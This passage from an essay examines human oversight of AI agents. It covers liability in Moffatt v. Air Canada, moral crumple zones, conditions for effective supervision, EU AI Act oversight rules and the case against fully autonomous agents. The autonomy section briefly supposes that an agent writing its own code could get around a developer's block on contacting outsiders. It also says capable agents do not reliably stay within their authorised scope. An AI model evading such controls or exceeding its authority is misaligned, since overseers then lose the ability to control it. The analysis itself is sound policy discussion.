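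That method assumes a correct answer already exists. When the traveller sees the prices, she might notice that flying home on Sunday is cheaper than on Wednesday, and turn the trip into a short holiday. She had no such plan when she made the request, so the agent could not have found it in her records. It could have suggested the idea, but she would still have had to decide.

In their 2026 paper on oversight, Mitchell and colleagues go further and say that "perfect" agents are not even desirable, partly because people learn and improvise when things fail. The traveller may learn from a midnight arrival to mention landing times, but she could have learned the same thing from seeing two options, without the bad night.

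The reply that agents can learn or ask therefore answers much of this argument. The traveller still has to set the goal and revise it when the options differ in ways she cares about, but she doesn't have to watch the agent work. If she can cancel a booking for free within 24 hours, the agent can even book first and show her afterwards.

### Who may decide, and who answers for it

An agent can know what everyone wants and still not know whose preference should take priority. When an employer is paying for a trip, for example, the traveller may prefer the €180 flight and the finance department the €140 one. Someone with authority over the budget has to decide whose preference takes priority, either at the time or in advance.

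The online shop has the same problem. Its agent might correctly calculate that refunding every customer whose invoice went astray would cost €9,000 and bring in more than that in future sales, but the money still belongs to the shop. The owner could avoid approving each refund by authorising the agent beforehand to refund up to €50 per customer, though someone entitled to set that limit would still have to do so.

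This argument differs from most others for human involvement, which are about competence. Sterz and colleagues mention the hopes that people judge unusual cases and take account of social norms better than AI systems do. Both reasons would weaken if agents improved at these things. The owner's authority over the shop's money doesn't depend on whether she spends it more wisely than the agent would.

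An agent can use authority that someone has given it, but it has no money to compensate the people it harms, so someone else has to answer for what it does, though not necessarily a supervisor. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer in a conversation that apparently involved no employee.

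Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to another page on the site, the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot and bought two flights for a total of 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, and Air Canada then refused to refund the difference between the full and reduced fares.

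Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

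The ruling is a limited guide to other cases. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. The chatbot only gave information, whereas an agent might have issued the ticket, and the tribunal did not examine whether anyone at the airline was monitoring the chatbot. The tribunal based liability on negligence, so a company that had taken reasonable care might have avoided paying. If agents rarely made mistakes, careful companies might be able to use that defence more often. Customers would then bear the remaining losses unless the law made companies pay regardless of fault.

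The case also suggests that even if an agent rarely errs, the people it affects need someone who can hear a complaint and put things right. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Someone with authority to refund the difference could have ended the dispute that day, but Moffatt had to wait another year for the ruling.

### Responsibility without control

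A company can also give a supervisor responsibility without control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, analysed well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. Her examples include the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of an Air France flight. She calls it a "moral crumple zone" when people blame an operator who had only limited control over the system. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technology by leaving the nearest operator to take the blame, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

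The developer at the shop could end up in this position if her name is on the approval for a script whose effects she could not see. A more reliable agent might make the blame harsher, because people could assume she had only one rare failure to catch. A few famous accidents can show that misplaced blame occurs, but not how common it is. Operators sometimes have enough control to deserve the blame.

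Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight help to tell these situations apart. A supervisor needs:

- causal power over the system or its effects, which a broken stop button doesn't give her
- epistemic access, or enough knowledge to recognise a risk and the action that would reduce it
- self-control, which she may lack if the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander
- fitting intentions, or the wish to reduce the risk.

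One view holds that a supervisor is morally responsible if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. If the design of her job deprives her of any of these, she can't reliably prevent harm, and it is unfair to blame her when it happens. A developer lacks epistemic access if she sees a misleading description of a script, and she may also lack it if her knowledge has faded after years of supervising. A developer who understands the danger but approves the script to finish early deserves blame, because she lacks only fitting intentions.

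*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing a drone that gives this account some support. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash, than those who had one. But these are the overseers' own perceptions, and an employer, a court or a newspaper might still blame someone who had no meaningful choice.

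### What the EU's AI Act asks of supervisors

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's rule on human oversight, requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

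Article 14 covers Sterz and colleagues' four conditions unevenly.

| Condition | What Article 14 says the supervisor must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Causal power | Decide not to use the system, override or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state |
| Epistemic access | Understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly |
| Self-control | Remain aware of automation bias |
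| Fitting intentions | Nothing explicit |

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The article doesn't define "support", which could include manageable hours and workloads.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak substitute for self-control, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that making the work motivating and satisfying could improve supervisors' intentions, though designers may not be able to stop someone with a conflicting interest from supervising badly.

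Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

The Act's high-risk category includes stand-alone systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. It also includes AI embedded in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The shop's coding agent and the traveller's booking agent probably would not count as high-risk, but an agent that screened the shop's job applicants probably would.

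None of these high-risk duties applies yet, so nobody can observe whether Article 14 makes supervision more effective. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems embedded in products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed about 40 policies and found that they expect people to perform kinds of oversight that the available evidence suggests they cannot. He also argues that such policies help legitimise flawed systems and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for harm. An agency can adopt a flawed system, point to the human supervisor as the safeguard, and blame the supervisor if the safeguard fails.

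Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if this justification then won approval in a democratic review by the public.

Article 14 meets part of Green's objection, because it places duties on the companies that build the systems. It also requires effective oversight but doesn't specify what evidence would prove it. A deployer could get such evidence by planting errors, such as wrongly rejected job applications, and checking whether a hiring agent's supervisors find them. But the result might not hold after the next model update. The public review Green proposes would also be hard to extend to every private company.

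Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems also depends on what agencies would do without the rules. A rule makes things worse if it gives an agency an excuse to use a system it would otherwise have rejected, but if the agency would have used the system anyway, even a weak supervisor may prevent some harm. Green's survey of policies can't show which case is more common.

### The case against full autonomy

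Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They rank agents by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. Further up, the model chooses between paths, selects tools and decides whether to continue. A fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints".

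Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk rises with the control people give up. Errors accumulate over more steps, and a security breach can spread through more connected systems. As long as developers control which code an agent can use, they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent free to write any code might get around the block in a way they hadn't foreseen. Greater competence wouldn't remove this danger, since more capable agents do not reliably stay within their authorised scope. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit that would justify the risk and prefer semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control.

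They reached this conclusion by reviewing products, research and news coverage against 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. They did not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm. They found that more autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient, and their results more relevant, so their case depends on the last step to full autonomy adding little benefit, which the review doesn't measure separately.

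The definition also makes some agents hard to classify. The shop's coding agent writes a script and runs it, which matches the paper's short description of a fully autonomous agent. But if the agent runs inside a sandbox it can't change, it isn't acting beyond predefined constraints. This narrower reading makes the argument stronger, but the argument then has little bearing on daily supervision, because an agent could work unwatched for a year within fixed limits and still count as semi-autonomous.

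A more serious objection is that withholding an autonomous system can lead to deaths if the system is safer than people. For example, a hospital group might write a million prescriptions a year, with its doctors making a serious dosing error in one of every 1,000, where an agent would make one in every 10,000. Keeping the agent out would then mean 900 extra serious errors a year. Having doctors check every prescription the agent wrote could cancel the gain if they introduced a serious error into even one correct prescription in 1,000. Sterz and colleagues describe the irony of having a system overseen by the people whose imperfections it is meant to overcome.

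Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some people think AI could offset human error, and hope that more general systems could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. They reply that people should always keep some control, but they don't weigh that control against the harm a safer system would have prevented.

An average can hide the risk of many errors happening at once, though. Doctors mostly make their errors separately, while one faulty update could affect every prescription. A 1% chance each year of an update causing 90,000 errors would add 900 expected errors a year and cancel the agent's advantage. If someone could halt the system after 9,000 errors, the expected total would be 190 a year, compared with 1,000 for the doctors. In this example, the hospital is safest if the agent prescribes without a person approving each prescription, but someone can stop it.

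Such an agent would not be fully autonomous in the narrower sense, so the objection and the paper's conclusion can both be right. The objection counts against requiring a person to approve every action, but it does not show that anyone should build an agent that people can't stop. The hospital would also need good evidence that the agent's error rate is low.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the value of human control with a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only when they compared different warning systems. One success doesn't show that people are generally more reliable, and software could make the same comparison. But even a warning system that was never wrong could only report whether missiles were coming, and someone with the authority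 would still have to decide whether to fire back.
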